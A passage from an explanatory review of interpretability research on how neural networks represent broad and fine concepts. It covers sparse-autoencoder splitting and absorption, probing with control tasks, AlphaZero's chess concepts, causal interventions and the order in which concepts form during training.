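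Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had released. To measure how common it is, researchers train a linear probe for each first letter on the model's raw representations and treat the probes' outputs as the correct answers. They look for words where the probe detects the letter but the latent for that letter does not activate, and a latent for the particular word supplies the letter's direction instead. Bussmann and colleagues report an absorption rate of 0.49 for one common design with 65,536 latents, about 40 of them active at a time.

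Such a rate measures how often two tools disagree. Only the removal experiment shows that the probe was right about "short". First letters are also unusually easy to test, because anyone can look up the correct answer. Researchers can't look up the answer for most concepts, so the same rate may not apply to breeds of dog or kinds of speaker.

### Why broad and fine latents compete

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, shows that splitting and absorption follow from the loss itself. Suppose a dictionary has a "dog" latent with activation d and direction u, and a "Labrador" latent with activation l and direction v. Since every Labrador is a dog, l is above zero only when d is. We can then move a small part ε of the work from one latent to the other without changing their sum:

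d·u + l·v = (d − εl)·u + l·(v + εu)

The activation of "dog" falls by εl. The new "Labrador" direction is longer than the old one by about ε·cos θ, where θ is the angle between u and v. Shortening it back to length 1 raises the activation of "Labrador" by about εl·cos θ, so the total activation changes by

−εl · (1 − cos θ)

This is negative unless the two directions are identical, so the dictionary can always reduce its loss by making "dog" respond less to Labradors. The same step does not work for "dog" and "French", because some French texts contain no dogs, where the activation of "dog" would have to fall below zero.

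The loss rewards reducing the overlap between categories until none remains. Splitting removes the overlap by replacing the "dog" latent with one latent for each breed, and absorption does so by narrowing that latent to "dogs other than Labradors". Neither shows that the network lacks the general concept of a dog.

Dorrell also considers how far splitting can go. If two latents at right angles are active at 3 and 4, their total activation is 7. A single latent pointing at the same representation would need an activation of only 5. With enough latents, the dictionary with the lowest loss therefore has a latent for every direction in which the data lie. Its grain then comes from the collection of texts and is no longer much evidence about the network's concepts.

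Dorrell tested the theory on about 3,700 latents from a GPT-2 dictionary and found no pair that broke its conditions on text like that used in training. Some pairs did break them on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. One latent stood for islands and beaches in ordinary text, but in code it responded to nested indentation, and only when a latent for blank space did too. A dictionary can thus contain nested concepts when researchers apply it to unfamiliar text. The theory's conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and it assumes an ideal encoder and a penalty on total activation, which TopK designs do not have.

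Geometry imposes a different limit. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats a concept as a set of examples and examines which sets latents can pick out. In the standard design, a latent is active on one side of a flat boundary. Requiring several latents to be active at once picks out a convex region, which contains every point between any two of its members. If a Labrador's representation lies between those of two golden retrievers, no such combination can include both retrievers and exclude the Labrador. Splitting cannot solve this, although a more flexible decoder might.

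The same paper points out that a latent may look muddled only because no human word covers everything that activates it. If one latent responds to both tigers and cars, that set of examples is still a concept by the paper's definition. Whether it counts as one concept or two depends on the interpreter's vocabulary.

### Dictionaries with several levels

If the loss causes these problems, a different loss might fix them. Bussmann and colleagues nest several dictionaries inside one another, like Russian matryoshka dolls. Their largest experiment used 65,536 latents. The first 2,048 had to rebuild the representation alone, then the first 6,144, then 14,336, 30,720 and finally all of them. The loss is the sum of the errors at every size:

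L = Σ |x − x̂ₘ|², summed over the sizes m

where x̂ₘ uses only the first m latents. A small dictionary has no room for a latent for every word. If its "starts with S" latent ignored "short", nothing else would supply the missing direction, and the error would rise. The broad latent therefore has to cover every case, and later latents can add the details.

The nested dictionary works well for first letters. With about 40 latents active, its absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary dictionary, and it used an average of one latent per letter instead of three. In a small model trained on children's stories, a latent for female words and names stopped responding to "Lily" when an ordinary dictionary grew from 300 latents to 1,000. A nested dictionary of 25,000 latents had separate ones for Lily and Sue, as well as a general female latent without such gaps.

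The nested dictionary has modest drawbacks. It explained 70% of the variation in the model's representations instead of 72%, and it took about 50% longer to train.

*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds the hierarchy in more directly. It assigns each fine latent to a broader parent and allows the fine latent to be active only when the parent is. This prevents the parent from being inactive on its own special cases, as long as the tree links the right latents.

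They also show that researchers can easily see a hierarchy where there is none. Researchers often call one latent the parent of another if it is active whenever the other is. By this rule, a latent for words about time, such as "today" and "morning", was the parent of a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat", because the time latent was also very weakly active on the party names. A latent that is active on a fifth of all text can seem to be the parent of almost any other latent.

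Cao and colleagues therefore added a second condition. They trained a probe to find the direction of the finer concept, and required both parent and child to be among the five latents that best matched that direction. On GPT-2, the tree produced many more parent-child pairs that met both conditions than other designs, and it had about as little splitting and absorption as the nested dictionaries. However, many of its latents never became active, and some links in the tree still failed the second condition.

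These designs weaken the claim that a dictionary must have a single grain. They do not show which levels the network has, because researchers set the number of levels and the number of latents in each.

### Same data, different dictionaries

Even with all the settings fixed, the result can depend on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same representations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched each latent in one dictionary with a latent in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both matched those of the same latent in the other dictionary, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

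Two dictionaries of about 32,000 latents each for Pythia 160M, a small research model, shared only 42% of their latents. For Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 latents, the overlap was 30%. With nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in any one had no match in the other eight. The unshared latents were harder to interpret on average, but many had a clear meaning. For instance, one responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

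This is strong evidence against uniqueness for these dictionaries, but the amount of overlap depends heavily on their design. Paulo and Belrose mostly used TopK, and found more overlap with the older penalty on total activation. Leask and colleagues, who used that penalty, found that 94% of latents had a close counterpart in another dictionary of the same size. Overlap also rose with longer training. It fell as dictionaries grew, whereas we would expect it to rise if larger dictionaries were approaching a single true list.

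### The case for real units

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that this variation is compatible with a true list. Their theory assumes that every representation is a sum of a few directions, called atoms, from a fixed set. If the atoms appear in enough different combinations, any smaller dictionary that still describes every representation exactly must use at least twice as many entries for some representations.

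They compare this to inventing words. Someone who sees a tree beside a pavement every day might coin one word for the pair, but would then need a second word, meaning "without the pavement", to describe a tree alone. Having one word for the tree and another for the pavement is more efficient.

Real dictionaries are approximate and smaller than the full list. Peng and colleagues prove that, with suitable sparsity, such a dictionary should still recover the atoms most common in its training data, and a larger one should keep these and add rarer ones. On this account, dictionaries differ because each contains a different part of the same list. A version of the theorem for nested concepts implies that a large enough dictionary should have latents for both a parent concept and its child.

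They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-latent dictionaries had a match in every larger dictionary. When they trained dictionaries on different collections of text, 26 to 59% of the directions matched. For principal components, the share that matched was at most 15% and usually zero.

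The theory also predicts that broad latents lost through splitting will return in larger dictionaries. The table shows how often the best latent for "starts with a" responded to words with each of three beginnings.

| Dictionary size | "ab" words | "ap" words | "as" words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The broad latent may have returned because the largest dictionary could use more latents for each text, rather than because it was larger. It could use 128, while the small dictionaries could use only 32. When Peng and colleagues allowed 128 at every size, the gap at the middle sizes disappeared. They conclude that splitting may mostly come from forcing a dictionary to be too sparse. Allowing more latents is a promising remedy, but it also means that a setting determined whether the broad concept appeared.

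The result conflicts less with Dorrell's theory than it seems. A penalty on total activation always rewards merging "dog" with "Labrador", but a limit of 128 latents does not when a text needs fewer. Dorrell's endless splitting also requires far more latents than Peng and colleagues used. The right limit for a real model is hard to know because nobody knows how many atoms a text contains.

The case for atoms is therefore strongest for common concepts. It is hard to explain why 70% of directions persist across sizes if dictionaries are arbitrary. But the other 30% do not persist, and most directions failed to match in many of the comparisons between training collections. Paulo and Belrose's results fit the theory only partly. The latents that were active most often tended to appear in all nine dictionaries and the rarest in only one, but many unshared latents were also quite common. Peng and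 colleagues have not yet tested the theory on the internal layers of a language model, where most of the evidence for splitting and absorption comes from.

Even if the theory is right, it does not fix the direction of a nested concept. Let p and c be the directions of "dog" and "golden retriever", with activations a and b. For any positive number s,

a·p + b·c = (a + sb)·p + b·(c − sp)

The two dictionaries have the same number of latents, and matching latents respond to the same texts. Two equally good dictionaries could therefore both have a latent that responds to texts mentioning golden retrievers, but differ in which direction, when added to the representation of a dog, turns it into that of a golden retriever.

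## Whether a concept that can be read out is one the network uses

Researchers who train a sparse autoencoder have to work out afterwards what its latents stand for. With a probe, they first choose a concept, as broad or narrow as they like, and supply labelled examples of it. A good score shows that the distinction can be read from the network's activations, but the network may not use it.

### Training a probe

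The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a concept, such as "golden retriever", and collect inputs with labels that state whether each one has it.
2. Run the inputs through the network and record the representation x of each at one layer. The network's weights stay fixed from here on.
3. Fit a linear classifier that predicts the labels from the representations.
4. Test the classifier on inputs it did not see during fitting.
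5. Repeat for the other layers.

For a yes-or-no concept, the classifier estimates the probability that the concept is present as

p = σ(w · x + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Fitting changes only the weights w and the constant b. If x is (2, 1), w is (1.5, −1) and b is −1, the sum is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 and p is about 0.73.

### Control tasks

A probe can score well because the representations encode the concept, or because the probe has memorised the answers. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a way to tell these apart. It describes probes that read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. Such a probe might just recognise each word and remember its usual part of speech.

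A control task measures how far memory alone can take it. Each word in the vocabulary gets one of the 45 part-of-speech labels at random and keeps it everywhere. If "run" happens to get the label for adjectives, it counts as an adjective in every sentence. No rule of grammar predicts these labels, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. The measure is

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

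A linear probe reached 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 neurons scored 97.3% on the real task but 92.8% on the control, so its selectivity was only 4.5. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 neurons raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely lowered accuracy.

The larger probe also often mislabelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, while the linear probe correctly labelled it as singular. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the larger probe found separate cues for plurals and for proper nouns and combined them itself. So a powerful probe can draw a finer distinction than the network does.

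In an invented example, a language model reads stories about 400 animals with names like Rex, half of them dogs and half cats, and a probe has to tell which are dogs. For a finer distinction, the model reads stories about 400 dogs of four equally common breeds, and another probe has to name the breed. Both probes are tested on new stories about the same animals that appeared in the stories used to fit them. The control tasks assign each animal a random answer that stays the same in every story.

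| Task | Guessing | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog or cat | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| Which of four breeds | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 |

These probes give good evidence that the model represents "dog" but very little that it represents breeds, even though the breed score is more than twice what guessing would give and the dog score is not. A probe that had memorised the labels for 40% of the animals' names and guessed the rest would score 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70 on the dog task and 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.55 on the breed task, which are exactly the control scores. Memory could therefore explain nearly all of the breed result but not the dog result.

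The comparison is fair partly because both tasks involve 400 animals. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, found almost no selectivity for distinctions among a handful of words such as "every" and "no", because a probe can easily memorise so few words. Long phrases had so many combinations that the control score stayed near chance, so selectivity gave little information beyond the raw accuracy. Fine categories often have few members, so low selectivity for them may only reflect the size of the set.

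Critics also object to the control task itself. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the task treats "love" as always a noun or always a verb, while real English uses it as both, so the control may be too easy to be a fair comparison. The task also requires only the identity of the word being read, which the network's representations encode, so the control score depends on the network as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74% on random labels and so looked like the least selective of those tested, although other evidence in the paper suggested otherwise. Researchers still use the method, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents it as the standard check. It is a good guard against memorising, but it cannot show that the network uses what the probe finds.

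### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game, so any human concepts in its network could not have come from human labels or text. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for such concepts with help from Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion.

AlphaZero combines a network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. The researchers probed only the network. Some of the concepts they tested, such as king safety and mobility, came from the scoring formula of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program. They wrote another 116 themselves, many of them simple patterns on the board. They trained a separate probe for each concept at each of 20 layers and at many points in the network's training, using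 positions from 100,000 human games. A penalty on the weights limited each probe to a small fraction of the 16,384 numbers in a layer.

Many concepts were hard to read until about step 32,000 of a million, when probe scores began to climb quickly. In the trained network, scores typically rose over the first ten layers and then levelled off. From step 64,000 onwards, probes beyond the tenth layer explained more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score. In the version published in 2022, probes on the raw board and on the untrained network did much worse for many concepts, and probes for random labels failed everywhere, so the concepts had become readable through training.

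Stockfish's scores for threats and material balance were easiest to read in early layers and harder to read later, perhaps because the network uses them for an intermediate step and then discards them. A few concepts, many about pawns, were barely readable in any layer.

The probes' largest errors included 12 positions in which the probe for Stockfish's overall score was far too favourable to White. White could capture Black's queen in all 12. Stockfish's formula can leave out a pending capture because its search handles it separately. AlphaZero's network seems to account for the capture, so the probe read something close to Stockfish's concept but not identical to it.

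McGrath and colleagues also looked for signs that the network uses human concepts by predicting its estimate of who was winning from the values of those concepts. Material began to contribute to the prediction at about 16,000 training steps, and king safety and mobility from about 32,000. Before seeing these results, Kramnik compared games between versions of AlphaZero and noticed a similar order, with a solid grasp of material by 32,000 steps and a better sense of king safety by 64,000. The agreement makes it more plausible that the network uses these concepts, but the evidence is only correlational.

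The paper acknowledges that a probe may pick up something that merely accompanies the concept, and testing it on new positions does not help if the two also occur together there. Changing the position to separate them is often impossible. For example, if Black's queen cannot move without exposing the king to check, one can't remove the threat to the queen without changing something else about the position. Changing the network's activity directly avoids this problem, but may put the network into a state that no real position produces. There is also no score at which a concept clearly counts as present.

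### Concepts that people lacked

Probes can find only concepts that somebody has already defined. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched the same program for concepts that people did not have. For a given position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with an inferior one. They then looked for a vector v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, that satisfied

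v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

where z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the network's representations after t moves of the better and the worse line. Such a vector stands for something that AlphaZero's preferred plan increases.

The researchers then kept a vector only if positions that exemplified it helped another AI system learn to play similar positions. The vector also had to contain information found in the representations of AlphaZero's games but not in those of human games.

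Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions built around the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves, and tried again. In one position, most players would capture a pawn with the rook to keep attacking the black king. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to start slowly moving pieces to the other side of the board, which is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. An earlier version of the study (2023) reports that all four players improved.

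This is good evidence that AlphaZero's network contains patterns that strong players can learn from, but weaker evidence that it contains wholly new concepts. The evidence is a before-and-after comparison of four players, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Schut and colleagues note that the discoveries often combine familiar ideas in ways that break traditional principles, so the players may have mainly lacked the habit of applying these ideas in such positions. The vectors track the plans that AlphaZero prefers, which ties them to its choices more closely than an ordinary probe would. But the researchers found them without changing a vector to see whether AlphaZero's choice changed.

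### Removing what the probe found

If a network relies on a distinction, erasing that distinction from its representations should damage the output. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested this on BERT in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the directions it used from the representations, and trained another probe on what remained. They repeated this until no linear probe did noticeably better than always giving the most common answer. Then they used BERT to predict words from the altered representations.

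Removing directions can reduce accuracy regardless of what they encode, so the researchers also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. The table shows the results for BERT's last layer, from which the model predicted 94% of words correctly before any removal.

| Property | Categories | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words correct, random removal | Words correct, targeted removal |
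|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 41 | 76% | 738 | 12% | 7% |
| Part of speech, fine | 45 | 90% | 585 | 56% | 12% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 12 | 92% | 264 | 90% | 62% |
| Type of name | 19 | 94% | 133 | 93% | 83% |
| Start of a phrase | 2 | 85% | 36 | 94% | 94% |

Across all the properties tested, how accurately a probe could read a property had almost no relation to how much erasing it harmed the network. A probe could find the start of a phrase fairly well, but erasing that information did no harm. Probes could read coarse parts of speech about as well as types of name, but erasing the parts of speech did far more harm.

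Erasing fine part-of-speech labels from BERT's vectors does more damage than erasing coarse ones, but this doesn't establish that BERT uses the finer distinctions more. A fine label such as "plural noun" implies the coarse label "noun", so erasing the fine labels largely erases the coarse ones too, and the damage could come from losing either. A better test would remove only the differences between kinds of noun and leave "noun" intact. Erasing the fine labels also removes 585 of the vectors' 768 dimensions, which leaves little for any task. Elazar and colleagues decline to rank the properties because they had to remove such different numbers of dimensions for each.

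Removal can also erase more than the researchers intend. To check for this, they gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its final stage. Accuracy recovered fully for coarse parts of speech but reached only 74% for grammatical roles, so removing the roles must have erased other useful information too.

The method can also erase too little, because it removes only what a linear probe can find. When the researchers applied it to earlier layers, later layers sometimes recovered part of the property. So if erasing a concept does no damage, the network may not use the concept, may have a non-linear version of it, or may have finished using it before the layer where it was erased.

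The effect of removing a concept also depends on the task. In the table, BERT's input included the word it had to predict, so it was right 94% of the time. When the word was hidden, accuracy before removal was about 58%. Removing information about where phrases end then lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for random directions, and removing it from some of the middle layers lowered accuracy more than removing it from the last. BERT therefore does seem to make some use of phrase boundaries.

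The average can also hide large differences within one concept. When the word was hidden from the model, erasing coarse part-of-speech information cut its accuracy on conjunctions from 78% to 4%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. In one place where the model had predicted "and", it predicted "rotate" after the erasure.

### Swapping activity between inputs

Erasing a concept shows at most that the network needs it, but swapping in activity from another run can test a more exact hypothesis about what the network does with it. Geiger and colleagues explain the method with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. Suppose we think it first adds x and y, stores the sum at a certain place, and then adds z. We run it on (1, 2, 3) and on (4, 5, 6), copy the activity at that place from the second run into the first, and let the first run finish. If the hypothesis is right, the output should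 change from 6 to 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.

They also describe a tiny network in which a probe would be misleading. Its three neurons compute x + y, x + y + z, and z, and its output copies only the second. A probe can read x + y perfectly from the first neuron, but replacing that neuron's activity with its activity on another input doesn't change the output.

For a realistic test, they trained a version of BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither, and it was right 88% of the time. A person might solve the task in stages, for example by noticing that "odd idea" is narrower than "idea" and then working out what this means for the whole sentence. The researchers looked for places where BERT stored such intermediate relations. They drew 1,000 examples that it had answered correctly and made swaps between all pairs of them, about a million for each place they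 tested. Then they looked for the largest group of examples in which every swap had the effect the step-by-step account predicted.

Probes could decode the relation between the two object phrases at almost every location tested, and accounting for selectivity did not change this result. Swaps worked at only a few locations, including one in the fourth layer. The successful swaps are much stronger evidence than any probe score that the network uses the relation, but only for the examples in the group. The hypothesis did not fully hold for the rest.

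Swapping has its own ways to fail:

- The swap replaces everything stored at a place, so another piece of information there could be what changes the output.
- The resulting mixture of two inputs may never occur naturally, and the network's reaction to it may say little about its normal behaviour.
- If the network stores a concept in several pieces, as a fractured representation would, replacing one of them may change nothing even though the network relies on the concept.
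- Researchers who try many places and report the best one will sometimes find a match by chance.

The first problem is a reason to swap only a chosen subspace instead of the whole vector, as the RAVEL tests do with Paris and Tokyo.

### What a testable claim needs

Some philosophers think the claim "the network has learned this concept" is usually too vague for any of these tests to settle. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, argues that researchers rarely define what they mean by it and often support it with striking examples. He proposes that, for the claim to hold, some part of the network must become active when the concept is present, and removing or changing that part must change the role the concept plays in the network's predictions.

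He mainly criticizes the idea that single neurons or similar small units hold concepts. In a well-known study of image networks, researchers compared the region of a picture that activated a unit with the region that people had marked as, say, an airplane. They divided the area the two regions shared by the total area they covered, and counted anything above 0.04 as a match. Even the best examples reached only about 0.3. One network had up to 37 units for "airplane". In a follow-up, removing units reduced accuracy on the affected class by only about 8% on average.

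Freiesleben is right that 0.04 is a very low threshold, since two regions of equal size would reach it with an overlap of 8%. But he underrates the best units. Two equal regions that share half their area score only 0.33, so a score of 0.3 is a fairly good match. Removing one unit should also have only a small effect if 37 units contribute. His evidence counts against the idea that each concept has its own neuron, but much less against the idea that concepts correspond to directions or subspaces, which his definition allows as parts of a network. He accepts that networks probably learn some human concepts.

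His other objection also applies to directions. If every basketball in the examples is orange and nothing else is, a probe for "basketball" may detect the color orange instead, just as Räz suggests a network might detect a shiny tube instead of a plane. The test set therefore has to include brown basketballs and oranges. The 2023 version of the grandmaster study cites a finding that probing with different sets of examples can lead to inconsistent conclusions.

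The claim that a model "knows what a golden retriever is" is too vague to test. A testable claim could be that a three-dimensional subspace in layer 12 of a particular language model distinguishes golden retrievers from Labradors with a selectivity of at least 0.2, even in stories about freshly clipped dogs, whose coats no longer show their breed. A second part of the claim would be that replacing a retriever's values in this subspace with a Labrador's makes the word "feathering" at least ten times less likely in a description of the coat, while the same change in a random subspace has almost no effect.

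## The order in which training forms broad and fine concepts

AlphaZero's network began to take account of material earlier in training than king safety, so at least some concepts form in a definite order. For nested concepts such as animal, dog and golden retriever, the order matters because the distinctions learned last are the most likely to be missing or half-formed when training stops. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) derived the expected order for a very simple network in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*.

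### Why strong distinctions come first

Their network has an input layer, a hidden layer and an output layer, but no non-linear functions, which makes it a deep linear network. It can compute only what a single layer of weights could, but it learns differently. Each input is an item, such as a canary, and the desired output is a list of the item's properties, such as being able to fly.

A standard method, singular value decomposition, splits the table of items and properties into separate distinctions. For a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, these include animal against plant, bird against fish and tree against flower. Each distinction has a strength s, which is larger if more items and more properties vary along it. The strength a that the network has given the distinction by time t is

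a(t) = s · e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

Here a₀ is the small value that the random starting weights give the distinction, and τ is a constant that is larger when learning is slower. The S-shaped curve stays near a₀ for a while, climbs quickly and levels off at s.

The shape arises because the network has two layers of weights. Training corrects each layer in proportion to the weights in the other, so a grows at the rate (2/τ) · a · (s − a). While a is tiny, it grows exponentially, at a rate proportional to s.

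Suppose that animal against plant has a strength of 4, one breed against another has a strength of 1, both start at 0.01, and τ is 1. A distinction reaches half its final strength at

t = ln(s/a₀ − 1) / 2s

which is ln(399)/8, or about 0.75, for animal against plant and ln(99)/2, or about 2.3, for the breeds. At time 0.75, the network has learned only 4% of the breed distinction. The table adds a much weaker distinction, and compares this network with one that has a single layer of weights.

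| Distinction | Strength | Half-learned, two layers of weights | Half-learned, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal or plant | 4 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Two common breeds | 1 | 2.3 | 0.68 |
| Two rare breeds | 0.1 | 11.0 | 0.59 |

With one layer, the network learns everything at about the same time. The order therefore depends on depth as well as on the data.

To find out which distinctions are strong, Saxe and colleagues generated data from an evolutionary tree. Properties pass down the branches and occasionally mutate, so items with a recent common ancestor share more of them. They proved that broader splits are stronger in such data, so a deep linear network learns broad categories before fine ones. Partway through training, for example, it predicts that salmon can fly, because it has learned to separate animals from plants but not yet birds from fish.

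A network can learn a fine distinction before a broad one when groups within a broad category have such opposite properties that their similarity is negative. The split between those groups can then be stronger than the split between broad categories, and the network learns the stronger split first. This is unlikely for dog breeds, which share nearly all the properties that separate dogs from plants.

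For categories that are not nested but hidden among irrelevant items and properties, the theory also gives a limit on how small they can be. Suppose a category has K₁ items that tend to share K₂ properties, out of N₁ items and N₂ properties in total. Its coherence is

C = SNR · K₁K₂ / √(N₁N₂)

where SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, measures how much more common the properties are inside the category than outside it. If C is 1 or less, the network never learns the category. With 1,000 items, 1,600 properties and an SNR of 1, a category of 40 items sharing 40 properties has a coherence of 1.26, so the network can learn it. With 30 items the coherence falls to 0.95, and it can't. If the data described every item in twice as much detail, and the 30 items shared twice as many properties, the coherence would rise to 1.34. Richer data can thus bring finer categories within reach.

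These results rest on the strong assumptions that the network is linear, its starting weights are very small, its inputs are uncorrelated with one another, and learning is slow enough that the average over all the examples drives it. But in earlier simulations, a non-linear network learned in much the same order, separating animals from plants first and individual items last.

Kumar and colleagues attributed fractured concepts partly to language models being trained on arithmetic and calculus at the same time. The theory also complicates this explanation, because in it the network sees all the data from the beginning and still learns in stages.

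### How a concept becomes a consistent direction

Yang and colleagues found exact solutions for how a concept's direction becomes consistent across contexts in linear networks. Their measure of consistency is again the cosine between the direction for shape among red objects and the direction for shape among blue objects.

The two directions differ to the extent that the network also represents particular combinations, meaning whatever sets red squares and blue circles apart from blue squares and red circles. If ν is the strength of the combinations divided by the strength of shape, the score is

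α = (1 − ν) / (1 + ν)

At the end of training, the ν of a network with one hidden layer is the geometric mean of the ν of its inputs and the ν of its desired outputs. For example, if ν is 1 for the inputs and 0.25 for the desired outputs, the network's ν is 0.5 and its score is 0.33. The score is perfect if either the inputs or the desired outputs contain no combinations.

Adding layers moves the score closer to that of the desired outputs, which is 0.6 in this example. With six hidden layers, the last one ends with a score of 0.53. Depth therefore makes concepts more consistent if the outputs treat them more consistently than the inputs do, and less consistent otherwise.

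The process can also reverse if shape is stronger than the combinations. The network then learns shape first, which makes the directions nearly parallel, and they move apart again as it learns the combinations. With very small starting weights, the score comes close to 1 and stays there so long that it could look permanent in any real training run. Similarly, a network might first learn a single difference between golden retrievers and Labradors, and only later learn that the difference is smaller in puppies, because young golden retrievers have not yet grown their long coats. A less consistent direction can therefore be a sign that the network has learned a finer distinction.

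Non-linear functions weaken the consistency. Yang and colleagues proved that, in infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer, applying either of two types of non-linear function never moves the score further from zero. They tested the idea on larger models by removing the non-linear function from the block just before the layer they measured. In Gemma 4 E2B, a small language model from Google, this raised the score for all 18 concepts they tried, each a translation between two languages. Linear probes generalised at least as well as before for 17 of the 18, but the average gain was only about one percentage point. The proof also does not cover the function they removed.

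The exact solutions assume two concepts, each with two values, and an output layer that is always optimal. Small image networks that broke most of these assumptions still followed the main trends. Deeper networks ended with higher scores, and those with larger starting weights had lower peaks.

### Broad before fine in language models

Several studies have found that language models learn broad categories before fine ones, as Saxe and colleagues predict for linear networks, even though language models are far from linear. *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* (2026) describes a transformer trained on an artificial grammar with nested categories of words. By step 69,000, the transformer had learned the middle-level categories but not the finest ones, which it had learned by step 134,000. This evidence comes from two-dimensional plots of the word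 vectors, so the finest categories may have existed earlier in dimensions that the plots left out.

In *Humans and transformer LMs*, Jian and Manning (2026) studied real English by following GPT-2 small through 450 checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. A reader expects a person or an organisation after "gave it to the", whereas the next word after "walked to the" is probably a place. They measured how much the model's predictions differed between 35 verbs of giving and 36 verbs of motion, and between verbs of the same class.

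The model began to treat the two classes differently about 50 steps before it distinguished verbs within a class. For a second pair of classes, with verbs such as "speak" and "spray", both changes began together. The 50-step lead is weak evidence that classes form first, because the test for classes pools dozens of verbs and can detect a smaller difference. Later training gives more convincing evidence, because the difference between classes peaked by step 3,000, while verbs within a class continued to diverge until training ended at step 400,000.

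Jian and Manning also found that counting the words that follow each verb did not produce the same order. With little text, the counts made every verb look different, and verbs of giving became similar to one another only as the text grew. Their study covers only English verbs and grammatical constructions in one small model.

In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) controlled the categories by inventing eight entities with made-up names and arranging them in a tree with three levels of splits. Entities on the same branch shared made-up properties, which were the only evidence of the tree. They then continued training existing models for 5,000 steps, adding sentences about these properties to the ordinary text.

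After the training, a clustering method recovered the whole tree from the representations in OLMo 2 1B, an open model, and nearly all of it from those in the much smaller Pythia 160M. It could not do so before the training. The models also generalised along the tree: when the text gave a new property to one entity, they assigned a higher probability to its closest relative having that property than to more distant ones having it. This is good evidence that a transformer ends up with the structure the theory predicts. However, the researchers compared the trees only before and after training, so their results don't show which split appeared first.

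### Following concepts from one checkpoint to the next

All of these studies began with categories that the researchers had chosen. A sparse autoencoder can search without such a list, but if researchers train a separate one for each checkpoint, they can't easily tell which latents correspond. A crosscoder solves this by using one list of activations f for several checkpoints at once. Each checkpoint c has its own encoder and decoder:

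f = ReLU(Σ W_enc,c · x_c + b_enc), summed over the checkpoints

x̂_c = W_dec,c · f + b_dec,c

A latent's direction can have a different length at each checkpoint. The sparsity penalty shrinks the direction to almost nothing at checkpoints before the concept has formed, so the lengths show when the concept forms.

In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) applied this method to 32 checkpoints each of Pythia 160M and Pythia 6.9B. Some latents, mostly for single words or parts of words, were already present in the random network before training. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000. Before that, the models were mainly learning how common each word is and which words follow which.

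Latents that respond to the previous word formed first, roughly between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Those that depend on the wider context or detect a repeated sequence mostly formed between steps 10,000 and 100,000. A language model also rated the complexity of 100 latents from 1 to 5. More complex latents tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31, so complexity accounts for about a tenth of the variation in timing. A complex latent can still be broad rather than fine-grained. For example, a latent for reviews by critics is complex because it depends on a whole passage, but it covers a very wide range of words.

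In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) asked which latents affect a model's ability to make verbs agree with their subjects. They compared Pythia-1B after training on 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, the pieces of text a model reads. For each checkpoint, they estimated how much removing a latent would weaken the model's preference for the correct verb form. They then divided this effect by the sum of the latent's effects at all three checkpoints. If removal had effects of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the latent's shares would be 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25.

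| What the latent responds to | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ending "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "performance" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
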